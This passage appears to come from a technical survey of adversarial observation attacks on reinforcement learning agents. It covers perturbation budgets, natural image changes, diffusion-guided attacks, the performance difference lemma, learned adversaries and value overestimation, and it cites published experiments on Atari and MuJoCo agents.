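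The theorem also depends on the number of actions being finite. A robot that can turn its wheel to any angle usually has a slightly different best angle at every position. Its intrinsic neighbourhood then contains few observations apart from the true one, so the theorem covers almost no sensor errors. In *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) accept the theorem but report that training against worst-case perturbations reduced simulated robots' clean return by 32% to 72%. They attribute this to training getting stuck at poor policies. Those robots have continuous actions, so a real conflict between robustness and clean return may also contribute.

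The premise is better supported for Atari games, though for a different reason. Moving an object on the screen by one pixel usually changes some pixel values by far more than 1/255, so with that perturbation budget, the sets of allowed perturbed images around two genuine frames seldom overlap. The true frame can then still be identified from the perturbed image, and an agent that plays badly has misread a usable observation. Consistent with this explanation, Li and colleagues' own agents had almost the same return with and without a 10-step PGD attack in four Atari games.

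### Natural changes outside the epsilon ball

An epsilon ball can also be too small, because many changes move pixel values a long way without changing the right action. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested agents in five Atari games on six such changes: brightness and contrast, blur, rotation, shifting the picture, perspective, and compression artefacts. None required knowledge of the policy. Korkmaz measured the damage as the share of the possible score that the agent lost, where 0 means no loss and 1 means the lowest score in the game.

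For agents with ordinary training, these simple changes often did as much damage as the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the agent's action. In BankHeist, the agent lost 99.7% of its score when the picture was rotated by 1.4 degrees, compared with 98.2% under the attack. In JamesBond, it lost 86.5% when the picture was shifted by one pixel and 45.1% under the attack. Korkmaz used different strengths in different games, with rotations ranging from 1.4 to 5 degrees, so the figures show that damaging settings exist, but not how much damage a typical change of scene would do.

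Korkmaz then tested two kinds of agent trained to withstand pixel perturbations. SA-DDQN is Zhang and colleagues' training method applied to a variant of DQN, and RADIAL penalises overlap between the ranges that different actions' values can take under perturbation. The losses in BankHeist, at the same settings as before, were:

| Change | Ordinary training | SA-DDQN | RADIAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.971 | 0.881 | 0.959 |
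| Compression artefacts | 0.984 | 0.960 | 1.000 |
| Perspective | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Blur | 0.983 | 0.003 | 0.985 |
| Rotation | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| Shift | 0.989 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Robust training gave almost no protection here except against blur, which ruined the ordinary agent's performance but hardly affected SA-DDQN's. In Pong, blur lowered SA-DDQN's performance by 0.805 and eliminated the ordinary agent's.

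Korkmaz goes further and concludes that robust training makes agents more fragile to natural changes. Most of the changes in the table are strong enough to ruin every agent, so they can't settle this. Tests that vary the strength of a change give better evidence. Adding between 3.1 and 20 to every pixel's brightness had a negligible effect on the ordinary agent but caused a near-total collapse in the adversarially trained one. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, 3.1 is only about three times the largest change per pixel that SA-DDQN trains against, which is one level.

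An earlier experiment in *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (Korkmaz, 2021) suggests a reason. Korkmaz computed the smallest action-changing perturbations for SA-DDQN and for ordinary agents in three Atari games, and split them into spatial frequencies. The perturbations for SA-DDQN had more of their energy at low frequencies, which are patterns that vary slowly across the picture, than those for ordinary agents. Training had apparently made the SA-DDQN agents less sensitive to high frequencies, which look like fine speckle, but left them relatively sensitive to broad changes, of which a uniform change in brightness is the extreme case.

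### Perturbations that change the meaning

A rotated frame still shows everything the agent needs. In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) built SHIFT, an attack that changes what the frame shows. It uses a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image through many small corrections. They trained the model on unattacked episodes to generate a plausible next frame from the last few frames and actions. During an attack, they steer it towards frames that make the agent choose an action with a low value in the true state. A second network, trained to recognise abnormal frames, keeps the generated frames realistic.

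The attack has two versions. SHIFT-O continues from what really happened and alters a detail, for example by removing pedestrians from a crossing. A pedestrian vanishing between frames may reveal the attack. SHIFT-I continues from the false frames the agent has already seen, so it can build up an imaginary drive in which the car has already passed the crossing. These frames are consistent with one another, but a single true frame would expose the attack.

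Sun and colleagues compared these attacks with pixel perturbations and simple transformations in Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road. The agent was DP-DQN, which uses its own diffusion model to remove perturbations and then acts cautiously. An ordinary DQN has a return of 34.1 when not attacked. Structural similarity is a standard measure of how alike two images are, and identical images score 1.

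| Attack | Return | Actions changed | Structural similarity to the true frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, budget 1/255 | 30.0 | 3.5% | 0.997 |
| PGD, budget 15/255 | 29.0 | 3.2% | 0.746 |
| Rotation by 1 degree | 27.2 | 26.9% | 0.824 |
| Shift by 1 pixel | 26.8 | 22.1% | 0.605 |
| SHIFT-O | 21.8 | 22.8% | 0.999 |
| SHIFT-I | 10.6 | 51.4% | 0.990 |

Multiplying the PGD budget by 15 made the frames look much worse but lowered the agent's return by only one more point. SHIFT-O's frames were closer to the true ones than those of either PGD attack, yet they reduced the return far more, presumably because the objects that matter in such a game cover few pixels. The rotation changed more actions than SHIFT-O did, but the return fell only 6.9 points below the ordinary DQN's clean return, compared with 12.3 under SHIFT-O, because SHIFT-O is designed to cause harmful actions.

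Agents trained against pixel perturbations also did badly. Under the SHIFT-O attack, Li and colleagues' agent, CAR-DQN, had a return of −20.8 in Pong, where the lowest possible score is −21. In a driving simulator, its return under the same attack was 0.9. An ordinary DQN's return there was 9.8 under the attack and 40.3 without it.

These results are consistent with the theorem, which covers only usable observations. They do not show that every successful SHIFT frame was misleading, because Sun and colleagues count a frame as changed in meaning whenever the nearest frame the environment could produce is not the true one. Removing a cloud would qualify, although the right action stays the same. Some of the damage may therefore come from agents misreading usable frames. The rest may be unavoidable for any agent that relies on the camera alone, because an adversary that can show any realistic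 scene can make a dangerous state look exactly like a safe one.

### Choosing the perturbation set

Limits on how much each pixel can change remain common. *CIVA* (2026) uses one in its attack on DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment from camera images. The paper justifies the size of the limit on the grounds that a larger one would make the changes visually obvious and a much smaller one would barely harm the agent. Neither reason depends on whether the right action stays the same.

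In classification, a badly chosen budget can reward the wrong behaviour. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) altered handwritten digits, within the budget, until people read them as different digits. They tested a network that was certified, on 87% of the MNIST test images, to keep its original answer under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. Because the network kept its original answer when it should have changed it, it agreed with people on 60% of the digits altered by an automated procedure and 12% of those the team altered by hand, which is about chance.

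An agent can fail in the same way if its training penalises any change of action within the ball, since it may learn to ignore a small object that should make it brake. Shrinking the ball avoids this but leaves the agent vulnerable to larger changes that don't affect the right action, such as shifting the image by one pixel.

No simple measure of distance removes the conflict. Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding a distance that always places images with the same label closer together than images with different labels is as hard as the classification task. Anyone who had such a distance could label a new image by copying the label of its nearest neighbour. Intrinsic neighbourhoods have a similar problem. Their definition uses Q⋆, so determining exactly which observations belong in B⋆(s) requires knowing the best action in every state, which is what the agent is supposed to learn.

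Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing perturbed images that no longer fit their label from the benchmark, which raises their network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%. Restricting an adversary to intrinsic neighbourhoods similarly excludes perturbed observations that change an agent's right action. Both are reasonable ways to measure how well a network uses the information it receives. Predicting how much performance a robot will lose in use requires a perturbation set based on the errors its sensors can actually make, including misleading ones. The robot cannot skip those observations, because it has to act at every step.

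## How one mistaken action affects later steps

A false observation can make an agent take the wrong action, and the agent must then continue from the resulting state. A formula from 2002 gives the exact total loss for any number of wrong actions in any order.

### The performance difference lemma

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved the formula while studying how far a learning algorithm can safely change a policy in one update. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) also credits work by Howard from 1960. The lemma compares any two policies in the same environment. Since an attacked agent behaves like an unattacked agent with the policy π(a | ν(s)), it applies directly:

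V(s₀) − V_ν(s₀) = E [ Σₜ γᵗ ( V(sₜ) − Q(sₜ, aₜ) ) ]

The left side is the return that the agent loses from its starting state s₀ when the adversary ν chooses the agent's observations. On the right, V and Q are the policy's values without an attack, while the states sₜ and actions aₜ come from episodes under attack. Kakade and Langford call Q − V the advantage of an action, so V − Q is the advantage the agent gives up at that step. If the policy without an attack always takes the action with the highest Q, V − Q is the action gap of the action taken, and it is zero whenever the attack leaves the action unchanged.

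In words, the lost return is the discounted sum of the advantages given up, over the states that the perturbed agent actually visits.

The proof uses the fact that Q(sₜ, aₜ) is the expected value of the next reward plus γV(sₜ₊₁). On average, each term in the sum is therefore V(sₜ) minus the next reward minus γV(sₜ₊₁). Adding the discounted terms cancels every V except the first against the matching V from the step before. This leaves V(s₀) minus the discounted rewards, which is the left side.

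Suppose the corridor robot's policy is now a network that steps right on every true reading but left on some corrupted ones. The robot starts in cell 2, where its clean return is 9. The table uses the action gaps from the first section, 1.71 in cell 2 and 18.1 in cell 1.

| Where it steps left | Route | Return | Lost return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 2, once | 2, 1, 2, 3, charger | 7.29 | 1.71 |
| Cell 2, on every visit | 2, 1, 2, 1, … | 0 | 1.71 × (1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …) = 9 |
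| Cell 2, then cell 1 | 2, 1, stairwell | −9 | 1.71 + 0.9 × 18.1 = 18 |

The two wrong actions in the last row do twice as much harm as the endless series of them in the row above. Total harm depends on the number of wrong actions, which is all that robust accuracy measures, but also on the harm each one does and the states it leads to.

The lemma also shows why clean test runs are a poor basis for estimating the loss. Perturbing each observation in a recorded clean episode shows which actions change in that episode's states, but the formula uses the states of attacked episodes. A robot that starts in cell 2, for example, never enters cell 1 on a clean run. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* gives a version that uses states from the clean policy, but Q must then be the value under continued attack, which a clean run doesn't provide.

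Kakade and Langford faced the same mismatch when they compared a learned policy with the best possible one. They bounded its effect using the largest ratio between how often the two policies visit any state. If an attacked agent spends 20% of its time in a state that takes up 0.1% of clean episodes, the ratio is 200, and the true loss could be 200 times the loss measured on clean episodes. If clean episodes never include the state, the ratio is infinite and gives no bound.

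### One error in a hundred steps

Consider a task with 100 steps, each worth a reward of 1, with no discounting. At every step there is a 1% chance that a corrupted observation leads to a wrong answer or action. The average loss depends on how long the mistake lasts:

| What a mistake costs | Loss at 1% errors | Loss at 0.1% errors |
|---|---|---|
| One reward, as for a classifier | 1 | 0.1 |
| Ten rewards, then full recovery | 8.8 | 0.95 |
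| All remaining rewards | 37.2 | 4.9 |

An agent that never recovers from a mistake earns the reward at step t only if it has made no mistake so far, which has a probability of 0.99ᵗ. Those probabilities add up to 62.8, so it loses 37.2 on average. Only its first mistake reduces the reward, so it makes an average of 0.63 harmful mistakes per episode, compared with 1 for the classifier. But when that first mistake happens, it reduces the agent's total reward by an average of 59.

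Lowering the error rate reduces this agent's loss by a smaller proportion than the classifier's. At a 1% error rate the agent loses 37 times as much as the classifier, and at 0.1% it loses 49 times as much. Image classifiers under attack have much higher error rates than these. The most robust CIFAR-10 network in Bunzel's collection mislabels about a quarter of the images. An agent that erred that often and could not recover would earn about 3 of the 100 rewards.

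The first row of the table also describes an agent that operates in a stable system and recovers from a mistake within a step. If a car on a wide, straight road steers slightly wrong for a tenth of a second and immediately corrects itself, the mistake has little effect. For such an agent, the error rate is a fair measure of the loss, provided that every mistake does about the same harm.

### Bounds from imitation learning

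Small errors can grow over time in imitation learning, which trains a policy to copy an expert's recorded actions. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out that the usual theory of supervised learning does not fit this problem because the policy's actions influence its later inputs. They proved a bound on the loss that grows with the square of the number of steps. A University of Washington lecture simplifies this bound to T²ε, where T is the number of steps and ε here means the error rate on the expert's states.

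The bound holds because the policy makes at most Tε mistakes on average along the expert's route, and each mistake can lose at most the T rewards of the whole episode. If the agent can always recover from a mistake after losing at most u rewards, the same argument gives a bound of uTε, which grows only linearly with T. In the example above, the quadratic bound is 100 at a 1% error rate and 10 at 0.1%, compared with actual losses of 37.2 and 4.9. For the agent that loses ten rewards per mistake, the linear bounds at those error rates are 10 and 1, close to the actual losses of 8.8 and 0.95.

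Both bounds count mistakes, which makes little sense when a robot's actions are continuous. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that a learner can come within 1/n of an expert's action after n examples and still have an expected error rate of 100%, because it almost never matches the action exactly. Similarly, nearly any perturbation of the observation changes a continuous policy's action a little, so the share of changed actions is almost useless as a measure of robustness.

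The effect of a mistaken action depends on how large a deviation it causes and on whether that deviation then shrinks or grows. If deviations shrink to 90% of their size at every step, a push of size δ at every step never moves the robot more than 10δ off course. If they grow by 5% per step, a single push of size δ grows to about 130δ after 100 steps.

Simchowitz and colleagues proved that exponential growth of this kind can occur even when disturbances die out exponentially fast, both without control and under the expert's control. In their examples, the imitator's loss can be larger than its error on the expert's states by a factor of at least 1.05 to the power of the number of steps, up to a constant and a ceiling that depends on how smooth the imitator's policy is.

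The result applies only to a learner that learns from recorded demonstrations alone and does not know how the system responds to actions. The learner's policy must also be smooth and have no memory, and any randomness in it must be the same in every state.

The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own expert. Each expert's policy stabilises its own system but destabilises the other, and there are too few recordings to determine which system the learner is in. Sending no commands would be safe in both systems, but it would imitate either expert badly. In a simulation of such a system, sending no commands produced larger errors than any of the learned policies at first, but smaller errors in the long run.

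Relaxing these conditions can prevent the error from growing exponentially. Policies that commit to several actions at a time did better in the simulation, as did diffusion policies, whose randomness can vary with the state. Simple copying also works if the expert's demonstrations cover a wide enough range of states. But if the system is unstable without control, in some cases no method that uses only demonstrations can avoid exponential growth.

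During training, a reinforcement learning agent acts in its environment and often has to recover from its own mistakes, so this theorem does not apply to it. The point about stability still applies, because stability depends on both the policy and the environment. Two policies with the same return on unperturbed observations can recover very differently from a mistaken action.

An experiment by Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, illustrates this with CartPole, a simulation in which a moving cart must balance a pole. They trained five ordinary DQN agents that all reached a return of 500 without perturbation. They then added random, non-adversarial errors of up to 0.05 to each of the four readings. The mean return fell to 291, with one agent still at 500 and another down to 116.

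### Changed actions that cost nothing

Venkatesh and colleagues also compared several attacks on a task where some wrong actions reduce the reward much more than others. The agent moves in steps of 0.5 around a square floor 5 units wide. Reaching a patch of gold earns 10 points and hitting either of two bombs loses 10, and both end the episode. Any other step loses 1 point, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. A barrier forces the agent through a gap, and one of the bombs touches the gold. The adversary can shift each coordinate of the agent's reported position by up to 0.25, or half a step.

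The gradient attack was a standard ten-step PGD attack, which lowers the network's estimate for the action it would normally choose. At each step, a second attack tried 32 false positions, computed the action the agent would take in response to each, and showed the agent the position whose action had the lowest Q-value in the true state. A third attack was trained with reinforcement learning. The results are means over ten ordinary DQN agents.

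| Perturbation | Return |
|---|---|
| None | 4.08 |
| Random noise | 4.34 |
| Gradient attack | 4.06 |
| Search for the costliest action | −20.75 |
| Learned adversary | −18.12 |

The gradient attack changed the agent's preferred action in 28% of the states it visited, but the agent collected the gold as efficiently as before and its return was almost unchanged. Treating the 28% as a robust error rate would therefore greatly overstate the harm from this attack. With the same budget, the search reduced the return to about −21.

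Venkatesh and colleagues attribute the gradient attack's weakness to its low success rate, but this cannot be the whole explanation. The attack changed the action in only 47% of the states where some perturbation could have done so. A return of 4 corresponds to about seven steps, so the attack changed about two actions per episode. If each change had wasted even one step, the return would have dropped by about 2. It dropped by 0.02, so the new actions must have been nearly as good as the old ones.

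A changed action can be harmless. On an open floor, for example, an agent that needs to go up and right can do so in either order. The attack may even tend to cause such harmless changes, because an action is easiest to displace when another has almost the same estimated value. If the estimates are accurate, the action gap (the difference between the two actions' true values) is also tiny.

The search adversary also attacked one step at a time, without planning for later steps. It did at least as much damage as the learned adversary because Q already includes an action's long-term consequences. The difference between the two is small compared with the variation among agents, a standard deviation of more than 9 under either attack.

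Mistakes that each lose little reward can add up to a large loss if they recur. Venkatesh and colleagues ran a similar task on a 5-by-5 grid, where the adversary could report a neighbouring cell and episodes lasted up to 1,000 steps. An ordinary agent, which stored its Q values in a table, had a clean return of 7.35. Adversaries trained against agents of its kind reduced this to −612 on average, and the most damaging of a larger collection reduced it to −969. The bomb on this grid carries a penalty of only 10 and ends the episode, so losses of that size can come only from keeping the agent walking for hundreds of steps, much like the robot that oscillates between cells 1 and 2.

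### Choosing the moment

An adversary that can change only a few actions should change them where the discounted action gap is largest. In Pong, a wrong move just before the ball arrives can lose the point, while the same move made as the ball travels away from the paddle leaves time to correct it. Two policies that make the same number of mistakes can therefore have very different returns, depending on when the mistakes occur.

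Huang and colleagues' first attacks perturbed every frame. Later in 2017, Kos and Song tried perturbing only some frames (Tretschk, Oh and Fritz, 2018, *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals*). Also in 2017, Lin and colleagues proposed attacking only when the policy strongly preferred one action over another. A strong preference is a rough sign of a large action gap, though a stochastic policy can also be nearly certain about a choice that hardly matters.

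Lin and colleagues also proposed an attack that leads the agent, over several steps, to a state the adversary chose in advance. Tretschk and colleagues gave the agent a different goal. They attacked eight Pong agents that had learned to win points, three publicly available and five of their own. They trained a second network to add a small perturbation to each input, treating this network and the frozen agent as one large DQN that received a reward whenever the ball hit the middle fifth of the opponent's side.

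The agents with perturbed observations began to aim the ball for the middle, although their weights had not changed. Aiming a ball takes a series of coordinated moves, so the attack depends on the whole sequence of perturbations. An evaluation that scores each frame separately would detect some changed actions but not their combined effect.

### Adversaries that plan ahead

An attack that estimates how much each action lowers the agent's return can still get it wrong. Russo and Proutiere (2019), in *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies*, note that earlier gradient attacks relied on the policy or Q values of an unperturbed agent and did not optimise over whole trajectories. In the corridor, the Q value of stepping left in cell 2 is 7.29 for an unperturbed robot, so the step looks nearly harmless. If the adversary will also make the robot step left in cell 1, the value of the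 step in cell 2 is −9. A learned adversary can learn this because it trains on the returns under its own continued attack.

Two papers tested the difference on the same four agents, trained with PPO to make robots run or hop in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained an adversary that chooses the perturbation directly. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) added a second learned adversary, PA-AD, in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* The figures are mean returns over 50 episodes, with the same limit on perturbation size for every attack on a given robot.

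| Robot | No attack | Random noise | Largest change of action | Lowest action value | Zhang and colleagues' adversary | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

The attack in the fourth column changes the agent's action as much as it can at each step, regardless of the consequences. The next one, Robust Sarsa, learns an estimate of Q, then pushes the agent towards actions with low estimated values. The last two columns show the results for learned adversaries, which also take into account where the actions lead.

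For all four robots, attacks that considered how much an action would hurt performance did more damage than attacks that only tried to change the action, and attacks that planned ahead did the most. The robots also failed in different ways. Ant and HalfCheetah nearly stopped moving under the Robust Sarsa attack, but ran in the wrong direction under Zhang and colleagues' planning adversary.

Zhang and colleagues tried several settings for Robust Sarsa and for their own learned adversary and reported the most damaging result for each, so extra tuning may account for some of the advantage these two attacks have over the simpler ones. Tuning is less likely to explain the gap between Robust Sarsa and the learned adversary, because they tuned both.

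Learning to perturb video frames directly is much harder, because the adversary has to choose values for thousands of pixels at every step. PA-AD divides this task between a director and an actor. The director learns by reinforcement learning which action to push the agent towards, and the actor uses the agent's gradients to find a perturbation within the budget that pushes it that way. In an Atari game, the director therefore chooses among at most 18 actions per step. Sun and colleagues proved that a perfect director and a perfect actor would together form the worst possible adversary. Unlike the older adversary, PA-AD needs access to the agent's network.

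Their results for DQN agents in five Atari games are less tidy than those for the robots:

| Game | Budget | No attack | Displace the preferred action | Induce the worst-rated action | Zhang and colleagues' adversary | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | −10 | 14 | 20 | −21 |
| Freeway | 0.0003 | 34 | 12 | 15 | 34 | 9 |
| Boxing | 0.001 | 96 | 53 | 88 | 94 | 19 |
| RoadRunner | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 17,012 | 5,765 | 43,615 | 0 |
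| Seaquest | 0.0005 | 10,650 | 3,820 | 6,468 | 8,152 | 2,304 |

Like the 0.001 that Huang and colleagues used, all these budgets are smaller than one brightness level in an 8-bit image.

In every game here except RoadRunner, pushing the agent toward the action with the lowest estimated Q worked worse than pushing it away from its preferred action. With such small perturbation budgets, the worst action may often be out of reach, and a failed attempt can leave the agent's choice unchanged. The agent's Q estimates may also be wrong, especially for actions it rarely takes. Planning did not always add much. In Seaquest, a stronger version of the attack on the preferred action reduced the return to 2,337, about the same as PA-AD.

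### Learned adversaries as a measure of robustness

Zhang and colleagues' adversary barely affected the Atari agents, because it did not learn a good attack in the number of training steps that PA-AD needed. PA-AD made the Pong agent lose every point, while Zhang and colleagues' adversary, with the same budget, left the agent with a return of 20 out of a possible 21. The agent would have seemed almost perfectly robust if it had been tested only against Zhang and colleagues' adversary.

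The same problem affects agents with a defence. An Ant agent trained to withstand perturbations kept a return of 2,511 under Zhang and colleagues' adversary, the strongest known attack at the time, but its return was −1,296 under PA-AD.

An adversary can also fail to learn because its reward provides too little information. In CartPole, the agent earns the same reward at every step until the episode ends, so an adversary that never topples the pole gets no signal about which perturbations came close. When Venkatesh and colleagues trained adversaries against five defended agents, four of the adversaries never found an effective attack, but they did not count those results as evidence of robustness. When they trained new adversaries with a reward for tilting the pole and moving the cart off centre, the score of one defended agent fell from 500 to 100.

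Even successful training runs can produce adversaries that differ in strength. On the 5-by-5 grid, Venkatesh and colleagues trained three adversaries in the same way against ordinary agents, and the mean returns under the three had a standard deviation of 158. They therefore reported the average return over several adversaries and each agent's lowest return under any of them.

Each of these returns is only an upper bound on the worst-case return, so the lowest one over many attacks is the closest estimate. It makes sense to try simple attacks and more than one kind of learned adversary. PA-AD was the strongest attack on three of the four MuJoCo robots, but HalfCheetah's return was lower under the older adversary.

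## What perturbed observations do to value estimates

Many agents choose actions by comparing estimated values, and in several of the attacks above, the attacker uses the same estimates to find the most harmful action. A false observation also corrupts these estimates, and the results are easy to misread because they are values for a situation the agent isn't in.

### Value at the observation and value in the true state

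Suppose a robot drives on a surface that is either dry or icy and never changes. At each step it can drive fast or slowly. Driving slowly earns 0.5 on either surface. Driving fast earns 1 on a dry surface, but on ice it causes a crash that ends the episode with no reward. The best policy is to drive fast on a dry surface and slowly on ice. With γ = 0.99, this policy's value is 100 on a dry surface and 50 on ice. An adversary can make the robot's sensor report either surface.

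| True surface | Reported surface | Action | V at the reported surface | Q of that action on the true surface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | Dry | Fast | 100 | 100 |
| Dry | Ice | Slow | 50 | 99.5 |
| Ice | Ice | Slow | 50 | 50 |
| Ice | Dry | Fast | 100 | 0 |

The fourth column gives the robot's value estimate, and the last column gives its actual expected return if all later readings are correct. In the bottom row, the false reading raises the estimate from 50 to 100, while the expected return falls from 50 to 0. The value network has made no error, since 100 is the right value for a robot on a dry floor.

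A high value estimate is therefore no evidence that an agent is doing well. If the wheels only spun on the ice and the agent earned no reward, the estimate would stay at 100 for as long as the false readings continued. The missing rewards would eventually reveal the problem, because an estimate that stays at 100 implies a reward of 1 per step. But the difference between that reward and zero is only 1% of the estimate, which is easy to miss in a noisy task, and many robots receive no reward signal after training.

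An adversary that looks for the observation with the lowest V makes the same mistake. On ice it reports ice, because that has the lower value, and the robot drives safely. On a dry floor it also reports ice, which costs the robot 0.5 per step. The worst adversary reports a dry floor when the robot is on ice. In general, the most harmful observation ŝ for a single step is the one that minimises

Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Q(s, a)

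The false observation affects only the agent's choice of action, and the true state determines the value of that action, Q. If the attack will continue, Q must be the value under continued attack. The gradient that Li and colleagues derived for an adversary to follow, in their paper on the tension between optimality and robustness, reflects this. It weights the change in each action's probability, given the false observation, by the attacked agent's Q value for that action in the true state.

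Zhang and colleagues found the confusion in a 2018 attack by Pattanaik and colleagues, which follows the gradient of Q(ŝ, π(ŝ)) with respect to ŝ. Part of this gradient reflects how the action changes with the observation, and the rest reflects how the value would change if the robot actually moved to ŝ. Only the first part is relevant. Zhang and colleagues removed the second part by keeping the true state fixed inside Q, and found the corrected attack more successful.

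PPO learns an estimate of V but not of Q, so they adapted the attack to PPO by minimising V(ŝ). They then compared it with random noise and with Robust Sarsa, which learns its own estimate of the agent's Q. The table gives mean returns over 50 episodes.

| Robot | No attack | Random noise | Lowest V at the observation | Robust Sarsa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 | 2,915 | 1,799 | 779 |
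| Walker2d | 4,620 | 4,480 | 4,589 | 914 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 | 5,648 | 5,495 | 1,036 |

Perturbing observations to minimise V did about as little harm as random noise in Walker2d and Humanoid. But it substantially reduced Hopper's return, perhaps because the action that suits a low-value posture is often bad in other postures.

An attack that is aimed correctly can still fail if its estimate of Q is poor. Robust Sarsa trains its estimate with a penalty on large changes in Q when the action changes slightly. Without the penalty, Hopper's return under attack was 2,757 instead of 779, and Walker2d's was 2,225 instead of 914. Humanoid's return, however, was lower without the penalty. The largest proportional difference was for a pole-balancing agent trained with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an algorithm for continuous actions. Its return stayed at the full 1,000 when the attack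 was trained without the penalty and fell to 92 when the attack was trained with it.

### Overestimation from taking a maximum

Value estimates contain errors even when every observation is correct, and Q-learning turns these errors into a systematic upward bias. A DQN trains its estimate of Q(s, a) towards the target

Y = r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

Taking the maximum selects the action with the highest estimate, which is more likely to be an action whose value the network has overestimated. Suppose two actions are equally good, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Each estimate is right on average, but the larger of the two is too high by an average of σ/√π, or about 0.56σ. With 18 equally good actions, the most that an Atari game allows, the average overestimate is 1.82σ. The bias is much smaller when one action is clearly better.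 If there are two actions and one is better by 2σ, the maximum is only about 0.05σ too high on average.

The bias can build up because the target for one state contains the estimate for the next, a practice known as bootstrapping. If errors of the same size arise afresh at every step, the total bias B satisfies

B = 0.56σ + γB

so B = 0.56σ / (1 − γ), which is about 56σ when γ = 0.99. Real networks should do better than this, because few states have exact ties and the errors for different actions are usually correlated. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes the process as a feedback loop in which overestimated values spread backward to other estimates.

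The highest value estimate can be too high even when the errors aren't random. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2016) considered a state with m equally good actions whose estimates are right on average but not individually. If the mean squared error is C, the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)). For example, if one of two estimates is 1 too high and the other is 1 too low, their average is correct but their maximum is 1 too high.

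They also produced the bias without any noise. For each of ten equally good actions, they fitted a polynomial to the exact values at a selection of states. At almost every state, the highest of the ten curves was above the true value. More flexible polynomials passed through all the selected points but were less accurate between them, and the overestimation grew. A perturbed observation is often unlike anything in the training data, so its estimated value may be particularly prone to this error.

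To measure the bias in practice, van Hasselt and colleagues trained DQN on six Atari games, with six random seeds each, and compared its value estimates with the discounted returns that its best learned policies earned. The estimates were consistently too high, and in two games they were so high that the researchers had to plot them on a logarithmic scale. In those two games, the agent's score fell when the overestimation began.

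Their remedy, Double DQN, chooses the next action with one set of weights, θ, and evaluates it with another, θ⁻:

Y = r + γQ(s′, argmaxₐ′ Q(s′, a′; θ); θ⁻)

If the two sets of weights had independent errors, an action that the first set overestimated would get an unbiased estimate from the second. In Double DQN, the second set comes from an older copy of the same network, so the errors are only partly independent. Double DQN still estimated values much more accurately than DQN and scored higher on several games.

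Overestimation is harmless if it is uniform. In cell 2 of the corridor, stepping right is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and stepping left is worth 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29. If the robot overestimates every cell by 3, the estimates become 11.7 and 9.99, and it still steps right. If it overestimates only cell 1 by 3, stepping right is still worth 9 but stepping left seems to be worth 9.99, so the robot walks towards the stairwell. As van Hasselt and colleagues point out, in practice the errors differ between states and actions, so bootstrapping spreads wrong information about which states are better.

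### Perturbed observations in the learning target

After training, sensor noise can still inflate the highest value estimate at each step, but the network's weights are fixed, so the bias does not build up and it disappears when the noise stops. Noise during training, by contrast, can change the weights.

The effect depends on which observation of the next state enters the target. Suppose the robot from the first example is deciding whether to enter a hall with an icy floor, where its sensor will always report a dry one. Entering earns no reward. If the robot keeps its earlier estimates for dry and icy floors, three possible targets give three very different values for entering:

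| Learning target | Value of entering | Robot for which this value is correct |
|---|---|---|
| r + γ maxₐ Q(s′, a) | 49.5 | One that sees correctly in the hall |
| r + γ maxₐ Q(ŝ′, a) | 99 | One entering a hall that really is dry |
| r + γQ(s′, argmaxₐ Q(ŝ′, a)) | 0 | One that sees a dry floor and drives fast on the ice |

The first target uses the true next state and leaves out future sensor errors, so it is suitable for learning a clean policy but overestimates the return under attack. The second target evaluates the false observation as if it were true, so the robot would prefer the icy hall to a room worth 80.

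The third target uses the false observation to choose the action and the true state to evaluate it. Double DQN also separates choosing from evaluating, but with two sets of weights instead of two observations of the same moment. A simulator can supply both observations. A real robot that trains on its own readings usually has only the false one, so it has to use the second target. Its crashes will gradually lower its estimate for driving fast after a "dry" reading, by an amount that depends on how many of those readings in the training data are false.

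Random noise in the second target adds its own upward bias, even if the noise leaves each action's estimate correct on average. This happens because the average of a maximum is at least as large as the maximum of the averages. Collecting more data does not remove this bias, but it vanishes if the noise raises and lowers the estimates for all actions together, since the same action then always has the highest estimate.

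Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *Analysis and Improvement of Adversarial Training in DQN Agents With Adversarially-Guided Exploration*, showed that perturbed observations in a DQN's replay memory, the store of past transitions from which it learns, bias the expected difference between the target and the current estimate. For an adversary that only tries to change the agent's action, the condition they derived for this bias to shrink during training is that the adversary attacks fewer than half the steps. The derivation assumes that every attack succeeds and that the agent samples its memory uniformly.

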